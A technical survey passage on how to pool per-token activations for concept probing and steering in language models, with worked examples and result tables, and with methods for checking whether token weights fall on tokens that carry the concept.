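Images allow a more direct check because people can outline the object that the label names. Psomas and colleagues trained probes with several queries on frozen image models and compared each query's attention map with the object's location. Queries whose attention was sharper and more focused on the object contributed more to accuracy. Their own probe, which has one full-sized query per map, attended to the object rather than to shortcuts such as the water around a fish, and its queries often specialised in different parts.

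This is the best evidence here that useful learned weights tend to fall on the tokens where the labeled concept appears. It is a correlation across queries, from a task where the label names a visible object. The correlation may be weaker in text, where a punctuation token can store a concept that other words express.

Pathology labels pose the same problem as passage labels. A pathologist may record only that a slide contains a tumour, but software divides the slide into thousands of small patches, which have no labels of their own. Learning from such labels is called multiple-instance learning. The slide is a "bag", which is positive if at least one of its patches is. Attention-based versions give each patch a weight and classify the weighted average. AbMILP, the simplest version that Psomas and colleagues describe, scores the unchanged patch features with a single trained query, exactly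 as in a one-head attention probe.

Where a pathologist has also outlined the tumour, one can compare the attention heatmap with the outline. The two may not match even if the classifier is perfect, because one clearly tumorous patch is enough to make a bag positive. Suppose a tumour covers 500 of 10,000 patches and the probe puts 90% of its weight on 20 of those tumour patches. The heatmap then misses 96% of the tumour. Those 20 patches may be an excellent choice for pooling, but the heatmap would be misleading as a measure of the tumour's size.

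Slides without a tumour also need checking. Their weights must still sum to 1, so the heatmap will always highlight something, such as the patches that look most like a tumour or those that most clearly do not. The same applies to a passage without the concept. A weight of 0.4 on a word is that word's share of the probe's attention within the passage, and only the word's concept score, v · h_i, indicates whether the concept is there.

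## Selecting a few tokens instead of averaging all of them

An attention probe gives every token some weight, however small. A stricter approach keeps a few tokens, weights them equally and discards the rest. If we keep m tokens and c of them carry the concept, the separation formula gives (d/s) × c/√m. In the earlier example, 4 of 400 tokens carry the concept and d/s = 1. Keeping ten tokens that include all four gives a separation of 1.26. Ten tokens that include only one of the four give 0.32, compared with 0.20 for uniform averaging. Ten random tokens give 0.03 on average. Selection can therefore help even when it misses most of the concept tokens, but it has to be much better than chance.

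### Attention to a known phrase

Steering experiments often create positive examples by adding a phrase to a prompt. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) use attention to that phrase to select tokens. They ask a model for its thoughts on each of 400 general statements, such as "Money can't buy happiness". Half of the prompts have a prefix that activates the concept being steered, such as an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. In Llama-3.1-8B, every prompt ends with the same four template tokens, which mark the start of the model's reply: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break.

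All four tokens come after the prefix, so attention can carry information about the concept into each of them. Earlier methods chose one position by hand and used it in every layer. Davarmanesh and colleagues choose a token separately for each layer ℓ:

t_ℓ = argmax_t max_p [A_{t,1}(p) + … + A_{t,P}(p)].

Here t runs over the four template tokens and p over the prompts with a prefix. A_{t,j}(p) is the attention weight from token t to token j in that layer, and the first P tokens are the prefix. The method keeps the template token with the highest attention to the prefix in any single prompt.

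Suppose the opening marker gives the prefix 0.30 of its attention in one prompt and 0.60 in a second, while the closing marker gives it 0.45 and 0.50. If the other two tokens give less, the method selects the opening marker, because 0.60 is the highest value. Averaging over the two prompts would select the closing marker, whose average is 0.475, compared with 0.45 for the opening marker.

Attention-weighted pooling gives weight to tokens that receive attention. This method instead selects a token for the attention it gives to the concept phrase, and leaves the phrase's own states out of the concept vector. The researchers inserted the phrase themselves, so they already know which words express the concept. The method finds a later token whose state probably contains information from those words, but it doesn't identify the words themselves. Because the formula measures attention to a known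 phrase, it can't be applied to an ordinary film review in which no phrase has been marked.

Davarmanesh and colleagues tested the method on 512 concepts in five classes: fears, loved places, personas, experts and moods. They steered Llama-3.1-8B with each concept vector and asked the model five questions. GPT-4o scored each answer 1 if it showed the concept and 0 if it didn't, and the researchers kept the best score from six steering strengths. The resulting percentages are average scores, although the researchers describe them as shares of concepts steered, so a concept that succeeds on four of five questions contributes 80%.

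The vectors in the table come from a recursive feature machine, a nonlinear predictor that repeatedly learns which directions in its input most affect its output.

| Token used | Fears | Loved places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
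| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Selected by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

The choice of token greatly affects the score, even among four neighbouring tokens with no content of their own. For fears, the score drops from 74.5% at the opening marker to 9.3% at the next token. Selecting by attention scores 17 percentage points higher on average than using the best single token.

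A stricter comparison uses the best fixed token for each class, which gives 74.5, 76.7, 62.5, 54.7 and 99.0%, or 73.5% on average. Attention still leads by 4.7 points, but only because of the experts class. On the other four classes, it does about as well as the best fixed token. That is still valuable, since finding the best token by trial and error requires steering the model with each candidate and judging the results. Choosing separately in each layer may matter more for experts, because no single token comes close to attention's 78.6% on that class.

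The DiffMean results support the method more strongly. Selection by attention averages 74.4%, compared with 67.0% for the best fixed token per class. It gains 3 to 17 points in every class except moods, where the two are equal.

The rule for combining prompts is less well justified. Averaging each token's attention over all prompts, instead of taking the maximum, lowers the recursive feature machine's score from 78.2% to 73.1%. Most of the drop is in the "loved places" category, where the score falls from 77.9% to 52.7%. With the maximum, one prompt out of 200 can determine the token choice for a whole layer, and nothing in the method explains why that should work better.

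Davarmanesh and colleagues also tried selecting the token whose state differed most between prompts with and without the prefix, but selecting by attention worked better. They suggest this is because a prefix also changes states in ways unrelated to the concept, for instance by shifting the positions of all later tokens.

### Attention as a graded label

A prefix need not affect every prompt equally. Telling a model to act like someone afraid of snakes should change its answer to a question about fears more than its answer to a question about the colour of the sky. Ordinary labels ignore this difference, because they give every prompt with the prefix a 1 and every other prompt a 0. Davarmanesh and colleagues replace the 1 with the selected token's total attention to the prefix:

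y_p = A_{t_ℓ,1}(p) + … + A_{t_ℓ,P}(p).

Prompts without the prefix keep the label 0. In the two-prompt example, the labels become 0.30 and 0.60. A predictor then learns to estimate these soft labels from the selected token's state, and its most important direction becomes the concept vector.

The effect is easiest to see in linear regression. Before the regression corrects for correlations between dimensions, its direction is the covariance between states and labels. That is proportional to

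(average state of the prompts with the prefix, weighted by y_p) − (average state of all prompts).

This points in the same direction as DiffMean when the labels are equal, but with soft labels the second prompt in the example counts twice as much as the first. The method therefore uses attention both to select a token within each prompt and to weight the prompts.

Soft labels raised the average score on Llama-3.1-8B from 78.2% to 94.8% with the recursive feature machine, and from 50.8% to 83.5% with linear regression. The researchers tried ten steering strengths with soft labels but only six with ordinary labels, which gave each question more chances to succeed with soft labels. The extra strengths do not explain the gain, because ordinary labels still averaged about 78% with the same ten.

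Results on larger models were mixed. Soft labels improved Llama-3.3-70B from 74.7% to 83.0% but reduced Llama-3.1-70B from 83.0% to 72.5%. With 1,200 statements instead of 400, Llama-3.1-70B scored 84.3% with soft labels and 83.4% with ordinary ones, so soft labels may need more data in some models.

Attention to the prefix can also help decide which layers to steer. For each head and prompt, Davarmanesh and colleagues test whether the selected token gives the prefix more attention than chance would. They shuffle the token's attention weights among positions 500 times, excluding its attention to itself and to the first token, which acts as an attention sink. If the prefix fills 6 of the 30 shuffled positions, it gets a fifth of the shuffled attention on average. The result is significant if at most 1% of the shuffles give the prefix at least as much attention as it actually received. A layer's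 score is the proportion of significant results across its heads and the prompts.

In a test on 25 concepts, steering the highest-scoring layers worked much better than steering the lowest-scoring ones. But Llama-3.1-8B did best when the researchers steered all the layers they considered. Llama-3.3-70B did best when they steered about 70 of its 80 layers, and about as well when they steered half of them.

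### How a few tokens come to stand out

If no phrase is known, one can select tokens by their concept scores. Goldberg and colleagues call a token a SuperActivator if its score exceeds a threshold chosen for the concept. To explain why concept scores have a long upper tail, they start with concept-aligned heads, where the attention between two tokens rises with the product of their concept scores and the head's output adds to those scores.

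Let s_i be the concept score of token i. If the head does nothing else, the score after the layer is

s_i' = s_i + λ (α_{i,1} s_1 + … + α_{i,N} s_N),

where the weights α_{i,j} are a softmax over γ s_i s_j for all N tokens. The constant γ controls how strongly attention depends on the concept scores, and λ controls how much the head adds. A token with a score of 0 attends to all tokens equally. A token with a high positive score attends mainly to the token with the highest score, so it gains more.

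Goldberg and colleagues prove that this head widens every gap between two unequal scores:

new gap = (1 + λγV) × old gap.

Here V is the attention-weighted variance of the tokens' scores, averaged over the attention patterns that arise as the attending token's score moves across the gap. V is positive unless all tokens have the same score.

In an example with ten tokens, eight score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 3, with λ = 0.2 and γ = 0.3. In the first layer, V is 1.13 for the gap between 0 and 1, so that gap grows by a factor of 1 + 0.06 × 1.13 = 1.068. For the gap between 1 and 3, V is 1.87 and the factor is 1.112. The table shows the effect of applying the same head repeatedly.

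| Layers applied | Eight ordinary tokens | Middle token | Top token | Lower gap | Upper gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.15 | 3.37 | 1.07 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 1.65 | 4.56 | 1.31 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 2.92 | 6.52 | 2.03 | 3.60 |
| 10 | 9.34 | 12.53 | 16.23 | 3.20 | 3.70 |
| 20 | 93.6 | 96.8 | 100.5 | 3.20 | 3.70 |

Over the first three layers, the upper gap grows by 46% and the lower one by 31%, so the top token pulls away from the rest. Under a second theorem, gaps grow faster at higher scores as long as the scores, weighted by attention, are skewed towards high values.

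From the fourth layer on, however, the lower gap grows faster, because the middle and top tokens both attend mostly to the top token and receive nearly the same addition. Eventually the ordinary tokens attend to it too, and the gaps stop growing while the top score rises by 20% per layer. After 20 layers, the ordinary tokens have reached 93% of the top score, so the top token no longer stands out in relative terms. Goldberg and colleagues call this equalisation and argue that real models have too few layers, and too much interference from other components, to reach it.

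The theory explains how heads amplify an existing skew but not where the skew comes from. When other parts of the model add noise, the theorem guarantees growth only for gaps that are already large compared with the noise. The equations also have no causal mask. In a causal model, a high-scoring token could raise the scores only of tokens that come after it.

Experiments on real models support part of the account. For every concept in every model, the researchers found at least one head that aligned with the concept more strongly than with 5,000 random directions, with a median of six such heads. They then switched heads off and measured the gap between the top 5% of concept scores and the scores near the median. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, switching off the most aligned heads first reduced this gap more than switching off heads in random order. They measured the gap only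 immediately after the affected layer, so the results don't establish that these heads are responsible for successful detection at later layers.

### Detecting a concept from its highest score

A passage contains a SuperActivator when its highest concept score exceeds the threshold. Detection with SuperActivators is therefore max pooling of concept scores, the rule that Wu and colleagues use in *AxBench*.

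Whether the maximum is better than the average depends on how unevenly the concept shifts the scores. The table gives the calculated AUROC for the earlier example with 400 tokens and independent, normally distributed noise. The total shift is the same in both rows.

| Effect of the concept | Uniform average | Highest score | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens shift by 1 standard deviation each | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
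| One token shifts by 4 standard deviations | 0.56 | 0.89 | Above 0.99 |

The highest of 400 noise scores is about 3 standard deviations above the mean. If the concept raises a token's score by only 1 standard deviation, that token rarely exceeds the highest noise score, so the maximum usually comes from a token without the concept. The token usually does exceed it if the shift is 4 standard deviations. Max pooling therefore beats averaging only when the scores have the long upper tail that Goldberg and colleagues observe.

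They compared detection rules on images and text, using separate validation data to choose the layer and threshold for each concept and rule. The table shows F1 scores for linear probes on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. COCO contains everyday photographs, GoEmotions contains Reddit comments labelled with emotions, and El Capitan contains reviews of an Apple operating system. PERSUADE contains school essays, and its concepts are counterclaims and rebuttals.

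| Dataset | Highest token score | Average token score | Average state with its own probe | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.83 | 0.67 | – | 0.36 |
| GoEmotions | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| PERSUADE | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| El Capitan | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

The second and third results columns both use uniform averaging. The second uses a probe derived from individual tokens, while the third uses a new probe trained on the averaged states, which is closer to how people normally use mean pooling. Against this stronger version, the advantage of the maximum on GoEmotions falls from 0.17 to 0.10. Across all three text datasets, the advantage is between 0.09 and 0.12.

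The way the GoEmotions texts were built also favours selection. Goldberg and colleagues had GPT-4o surround each emotional comment with neutral filler, so that the emotion's position would be known. The filler dilutes the average but adds only a few chances of an accidental high score. They padded a sarcasm dataset in a similar way, but there the maximum had the highest F1 in only one of eight combinations of model and concept vector. They suspect artefacts from the generated text but did not find the cause.

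To see how far the useful signal extends, they varied the threshold, setting it so that a chosen share of tokens inside the labelled regions scored above it. F1 usually peaked when this share was 5 to 10%. A lower threshold includes more tokens that carry the concept, but it also causes more false alarms. If 2% of tokens without the concept exceed the threshold, a 400-token passage without the concept has a 99.97% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independence. Reducing that chance to 4% requires a threshold that only one in 10,000 tokens without the concept exceeds.

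In their summary on the blog DebugML, the researchers say detection works best when it uses only a small fraction of the most active tokens. But the rule takes the single highest score at every setting, and only the threshold changes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that averaging the top 5 to 10% of a passage's tokens is the best way to pool them.

A threshold fixed at 10% for every concept beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets. On PERSUADE, it reduced F1 from 0.64 to 0.52, below the 0.55 from averaging the states, so tuning the threshold can determine which rule scores higher.

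Most passages with the concept had fewer than one SuperActivator for every five tokens in the labelled region. Unlike attention sinks, SuperActivators did not clearly cluster at any relative position in the text. Goldberg and colleagues subtract the average state at each layer and normalise the states before scoring them, which should also limit the influence of sinks.

They also pooled the selected tokens by averaging the states of each passage's SuperActivators, which gives these tokens equal weights and all others zero. They then used this average, instead of the usual concept vector, as the target for attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of the input contributes to the input's similarity to the target.

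On COCO, with the same model and probes, they compared the maps from nine attribution methods with outlines drawn by people. The average F1 was 0.40 with the concept vector as the target and 0.43 with the pooled vector, which did at least as well for all nine methods. A plain map of the concept scores, without any attribution method, reached 0.65, higher than the best map with the pooled target (0.55). On Pascal, another image dataset, the best maps with the pooled target reached 0.72, higher than the plain map (0.59).

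These comparisons include only examples that have the concept and at least one SuperActivator, so they measure how well the maps locate a concept once selection has succeeded.

### When the direction comes from the last token

Max pooling can fail badly when the direction was learned at a different position. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on true and false answers to questions and on positive and negative Yelp reviews. They fitted each direction on last-token states, then scored new texts either at the last token or by the highest score of any token. For mean pooling, they fitted a new direction on the averaged states. The table shows the AUROC.

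| Concept | Model | Last token | Highest token score | Mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | 0.865 | 0.950 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.956 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.989 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | 0.890 | 0.983 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | 0.928 | 0.991 |

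The maximum was worse than the last token in all six cases, by 0.043 to 0.101. States at other positions have their own averages and spread along the direction. Suppose true answers score 2 on average and false ones score 0 at the last token. If the word "the" scores about 4 in every text, the highest score will usually come from "the" and won't depend on whether the answer is true.

Sadeghi and Becker note that their result does not show that directions fitted on all tokens would do worse. Goldberg and colleagues fitted theirs on individual tokens and found that the last token did badly, with an F1 of 0.21 on GoEmotions. Each study therefore put the other's preferred rule at a disadvantage, because it did not fit the direction at the position where that rule applied it. A fair comparison would fit a separate direction for each rule.

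Such a comparison may not always favour the maximum. Sadeghi and Becker also computed directions from averaged states and scored each text by its highest-scoring token. This never worked better than using the last token. The directions and the tokens they score are still mismatched, since an average state differs from the state of any single token.

Mean pooling did not have that disadvantage. It did slightly better than the last token on sentiment, but none of those differences was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. On truthfulness it did worse in all three models, significantly so in two. A review can express an opinion throughout, while the truth of an answer may depend on one word and become clear only at the end.

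### Choosing tokens by their meaning

For factual answers, we can often tell which words matter without looking inside the model. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia with "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a large city on the coast." Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" would correct the answer, while replacing "large" would not. "Sydney" is the exact answer, and its tokens are the exact answer tokens.

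Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect errors from the states of such tokens. They found that information about truthfulness is concentrated in these tokens and that using them improves error detection considerably. But the probes did not generalise well to other datasets, so finding the right tokens did not produce a single truth direction that works across datasets.

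The tokens of the exact answer are "concept-bearing" in the annotated sense almost by definition, since changing them changes whether the answer is correct. They are also a sensible place to decode truthfulness, because a causal model's state at the end of "Sydney" can combine the question with the proposed answer. At "capital", near the start of the reply, no answer has appeared yet.

A relevant stretch of text can still be pooled in different ways. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker pooled only the answer, not the question, yet averaging the answer's tokens did worse than using its last token. The answers were often whole sentences, so most of the averaged tokens were not part of the exact answer within them.

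They also adapted Orgad and colleagues' classification of errors, which takes into account a model's repeated answers to the same question. For each of 4,000 factual questions, they collected the model's most likely answer and five sampled ones. A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted whether any of the six would be correct, with an AUROC between 0.915 and 0.945 across the three models. The model had not yet written an answer at that token, so there was no exact answer token to select.

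This probe estimates whether the model can reach a correct answer, while a probe on "Sydney" estimates whether a particular answer is true. The best token therefore depends on which of these the concept vector should represent.

To select tokens by meaning, a person, a rule or another language model must find the relevant words. This is easy for short factual answers, and a simple word list can find concepts with known markers, such as "because" for causation. Academic tone and politeness may have no small set of words whose replacement changes the label. Even with a word list, the state of the token after a marker may be more useful than the state of the marker itself, as in the earlier example of the full stop in "The film was dull."

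### The concept vector has to come first

Selecting tokens by concept score to find a concept vector is circular, because computing the scores requires a concept vector. One way around this is to compute DiffMean from all tokens, use it to score them, and recompute DiffMean from the highest-scoring ones. This can improve a good first estimate, but if the first estimate is bad, the selected tokens can reinforce its errors.

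As with saliency scores, weights that depend on the label can make a concept appear in pure noise. For example, if we label 400-token passages at random, then keep only the highest-scoring token of each positive passage but average all the tokens of each negative one, the two groups will be about 3 standard deviations apart along the first vector, and the second vector will appear to confirm the first.

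Keeping the highest-scoring token in both groups removes this bias because noise raises both groups' scores equally. If a real concept shifts one token by 4 standard deviations, the selected tokens differ between groups by about 1.1 standard deviations along the vector, compared with 0.01 for the averages of all tokens. The tokens selected from negative passages are also the most easily mistaken for the concept, so training on them may help a probe make finer distinctions.

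Treating both groups equally doesn't correct what the first vector responds to. If a vector for negative opinions also responds to adjectives in general, the highest-scoring tokens will include many adjectives. If negative reviews also contain more adjectives than positive ones, the second vector may respond to adjectives even more strongly. Repeating the procedure can strengthen this response while the detection score on similar reviews keeps improving.

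Goldberg and colleagues avoid the simplest form of circularity by fitting their vectors on labelled training data, choosing thresholds on validation data and measuring detection on a third set. SuperActivators thus make better use of an existing concept vector, but they still require labels. When labels are scarce, one can split the training passages in half, fit a vector on each half and use each vector to select tokens only in the other half. Accidental patterns in one half then have no systematic effect on the selection in the other, although any bias common to both remains.

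Attention to a known phrase and exact answer tokens avoid the problem altogether, because neither uses a concept vector to select tokens.

A vector that selects tokens well may not be the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions ranging from DiffMean to a version of it that gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. They measured steering while holding fixed how much it disrupted the model's predictions on neutral text. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to DiffMean than the best direction for detection was. One could therefore use a detection probe to select tokens, then compute DiffMean from those tokens' states for steering. Goldberg and colleagues did not test steering with their pooled vectors, which they used only as targets for attribution maps.

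## Checking the weights against tokens known to carry the concept

A heatmap of token weights can look convincing even if the weights have little to do with the concept. To test the weights, we need passages whose concept tokens are known, a measure for each sense of "concept-bearing", and controls that show how well the weights could score for reasons unrelated to the concept. The passages should be held out from fitting the concept vector and selecting layers and heads, and annotators should mark the tokens before seeing any weights.

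### Annotated tokens: lift and precision

The simplest measure is the lift, which compares the weight on the marked tokens with the share that uniform weights would give them. With K marked tokens out of T,

lift = (total weight on the marked tokens) / (K/T).

Suppose a passage has 400 tokens, of which 4 are marked. The first token, an attention sink, takes 60% of the weight, and the marked tokens together take 2.4%. Uniform weights would give the marked tokens 1%, so the lift is 2.4. If we drop the first token and divide the other weights by 0.4, the marked tokens have 6% of the weight and the lift is about 6.

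The lift of 2.4 applies to the vector pooled with the original weights. The lift of 6 measures how strongly attention is concentrated on the concept tokens relative to the rest of the text, and it applies to the pooled vector only if pooling also excludes the first token.

By the separation formula, weights beat uniform averaging only if their lift exceeds √(T/n), where n is the effective number of tokens. Suppose the four marked tokens all have the same weight, and the 395 other ordinary tokens all share another. With the first token included, n is 2.8, and the lift would have to exceed 12 if that token's concept score varied between passages like any other token's. Without the first token, n is 319 and a lift of 1.1 is enough.

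Precision among the top k is the share of the k highest-weighted tokens that are marked. In the example, the top four are the first token and three marked ones, so the precision is 0.75. Excluding the first token raises it to 1. If one marked token had 2.25% of the weight and the other three had 0.05% each, the lift excluding the first token would still be 6, but the precision would be only 0.25. Precision shows whether most of the marked tokens are among the highest-weighted, which lift can miss because it measures only their combined weight.

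Human marks are imperfect. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven text datasets with marked evidence. Its film-review annotators agreed with the majority at a Cohen's κ of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In some of the datasets, annotators marked enough evidence to justify the label but not all of it, so weight on an unmarked token isn't always a mistake. Edited pairs, such as Agarwal's passages with and without their marker words, avoid much of this uncertainty because the two versions differ in the concept tokens.

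### Decodable tokens: agreement with concept scores

We can test whether the weights are high on states that encode the concept by computing the rank correlation, within each passage, between the weights and the tokens' concept scores, v · h_i. If the state at the full stop in "The film was dull." encodes the negative verdict, weights concentrated there have a lift of 0 on the marked word "dull" but correlate well with the concept scores.

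Subtracting each word's average score in passages without the concept helps, because a common word may score highly everywhere. Comparing the weights with the concept scores is circular when the weights come from those scores, as with input times gradient for a linear probe on the average of the same states.

Decodable tokens may also affect the output. *DePass* (2025) scores a prompt's tokens with a truthfulness classifier and masks those that seem misleading. Masking them consistently made the models' answers more accurate, which links the scores to a causal effect on the output.

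### Causal tokens: comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues measure causal importance by removing the top-weighted tokens or keeping only those. If p is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction, then

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top tokens)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top tokens alone).

Good weights have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative. If that probability falls to 0.30 without the top tokens and to 0.85 with only the top tokens, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens to avoid depending on one cut-off. A test of weights for politeness should use the probability of an answer about politeness as p.

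They compared attention with gradients and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions for many altered copies of a text. The attention came from a layer that pooled the states of a recurrent network placed on top of BERT. The table shows two of the datasets. They measured agreement with the human marks by the area under the precision–recall curve. The e-SNLI dataset contains pairs of sentences in which the second may follow from the first.

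| Scores | Films, agreement | Films, comprehensiveness | Films, sufficiency | e-SNLI, agreement | e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | e-SNLI, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

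Attention had lower comprehensiveness than gradients and LIME on all seven datasets, which fits the 2019 removal experiments. It agreed with the annotators more than the other methods did on five datasets, but the results on the two with the longest documents are doubtful. On those two, the area under its precision–recall curve was 0.506 and 0.525, while no other method exceeded 0.074. Attention's high scores may reflect tied weights. If nearly all tokens had the same attention weight, a straight line between the ends of the curve would enclose an area of just over 0.5.

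Saliency scores can also identify tokens that affect a model's prediction yet disagree with human annotations. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that masking the tokens ranked highest by integrated gradients greatly reduced accuracy on a hate speech dataset, although the method missed many tokens that people had marked. It concentrated on a few explicit slurs, which may be enough to determine the label but leave out most of the hateful passage.

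### Controls

A lift of 6 could arise without any connection to the concept. Four controls test the likeliest alternatives:

- Shuffle the weights among tokens at similar positions. If the lift stays high, the weights favour a part of the passage and not the concept tokens within it.
- Weight each token by the rarity of its word. If this does as well, the attention or saliency scores may only be finding unusual words.
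- Take the weights from a randomly initialised copy of the model. A high lift then comes from the model's design or the way it splits text into tokens, and not from anything it learned.
- Score the same weights on an unrelated concept, such as place names in a test of hedging. A similar lift for both means that the weights favour informative words in general.

Position alone can have a large effect on lift. In the earlier 400-token example, where attention is divided evenly, concept tokens at positions 2 to 5 have a lift of 5, so an observed lift of 6 would be only slightly better than attention with no preference. This bias is steepest near the start of a passage, so shuffling there should use very short blocks of neighbouring tokens.

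With M shuffles, the p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real weights) / (M + 1). With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02.

### Planting the evidence

The words people mark as evidence for a label may not be the words a model relies on. Researchers can address this by adding evidence to the text and checking that the model uses it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, notes that this provides a ground truth for what the model relies on, which human marks alone can't provide.

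In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted invented tokens into film reviews and Wikipedia comments. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In another, that token counted only if a second token was present, and in the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. The added examples enlarged each dataset by 20%.

The models were tested on texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens, to confirm that the models used them. Models trained with the planted examples reached nearly 100% accuracy, while models trained on the original data reached 50%. The table shows each method's precision at k, where k is the number of decisive tokens, averaged over three datasets and three kinds of planted evidence. The integrated gradients results use the best baseline for each model.

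| Method | BERT | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Input times gradient | 0.44 | 0.82 |

The gradient norm, the simplest method, was by far the best for BERT and the worst for the recurrent network. When the evidence was two tokens, the method's precision on the recurrent network was about 0.5, which typically means it found one token and missed the other. Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because its states also bypass each layer unchanged. The result is encouraging for pooling but indirect, since the gradients were taken with respect to the input embeddings, not the hidden states of a later layer.

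Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested attention in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Only the articles predicted the label, so a model with over 97% accuracy had to use them.

The model pooled the states of a recurrent network with a learned attention layer. In the first training run, the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, a lift of only 1.1. In two further datasets, the articles in one half of each review predicted the label, while those in the other half were decoys unrelated to it. The table shows averages over 11 training runs.

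| Position of the decisive articles | Attention on them | Their lift | Attention on decoys | Decoys' lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3% | 1.3 | – | – |
| First half | 15.9% | 3.9 | 5.9% | 1.6 |
| Second half | 12.0% | 3.2 | 12.6% | 3.1 |

When the decisive articles were in the second half, their lift was 3.2, but this does not indicate success because the decoys' lift was almost as high. When the decisive articles were in the first half, results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, which the average does not show. One of these models attended almost exclusively to the right articles, but the pattern did not hold when the researchers trained others.

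The attention weights failed to locate the planted words, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention can hardly explain such a model. This failure is less serious for pooling, because the pooled vector still gave the right label over 97% of the time. The weights may have fallen on neighbouring states to which the network had copied the evidence, but the experiment did not measure this.

Zhou and colleagues tested saliency methods only on images. They added artefacts such as watermarks to bird photographs, again with random labels, and measured how much of the saliency fell inside the altered region. SHAP, which estimates each feature's average effect over many combinations of features, did best of the five methods. It placed 69% of its scores in regions that covered 40% of the image on average, a lift of 1.7.

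In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) planted misleading passages in long texts and tried to trace Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers back to them. Attention from the answer, averaged over all heads and layers, had a precision of 0.72 to 0.87 on six datasets, compared with 0.05 to 0.33 for gradients. These scores are for finding whole passages. Attention could still have failed a test against marked words, because within a passage it tended to concentrate on a few tokens such as full stops.

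### Why deletion tests can mislead

As with occlusion, deleting the top tokens can change the output merely because the damaged text is unlike the training data. Keeping only the top tokens usually makes this problem worse, because it can reduce a review to a short list of unconnected words.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They greatly raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores by changing only how it behaved on the damaged texts. Its predictions and explanations on normal texts stayed the same.

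Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how far the result depends on the type of damage. They tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each text, they kept the top fifth of the tokens and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other examples, excluding words that point to a label. They then calculated the share of the prediction that survived,

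(score with the kept tokens − score of an empty text) / (score of the full text − score of an empty text).

In their illustration, a short film review scores 0.78 and an empty text scores 0.50, a difference of 0.28. When all the words except two adjectives are deleted, the score is 0.72, which preserves 0.22/0.28 = 79% of that difference. When the other words are replaced instead of deleted, the score is 0.61, which preserves only 39%.

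The win rate is the percentage of random token sets of the same size that preserve less of the prediction than the chosen tokens do, so 50% is chance. The table shows three results for attention.

| Model and dataset | Other tokens deleted | Other tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, IMDb film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

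On e-SNLI, the same Llama-3.2 attention weights look very good with deletion but worse than chance with replacement. On the much longer IMDb reviews, deletion gives a lower figure than replacement. Only the Qwen result holds with both methods.

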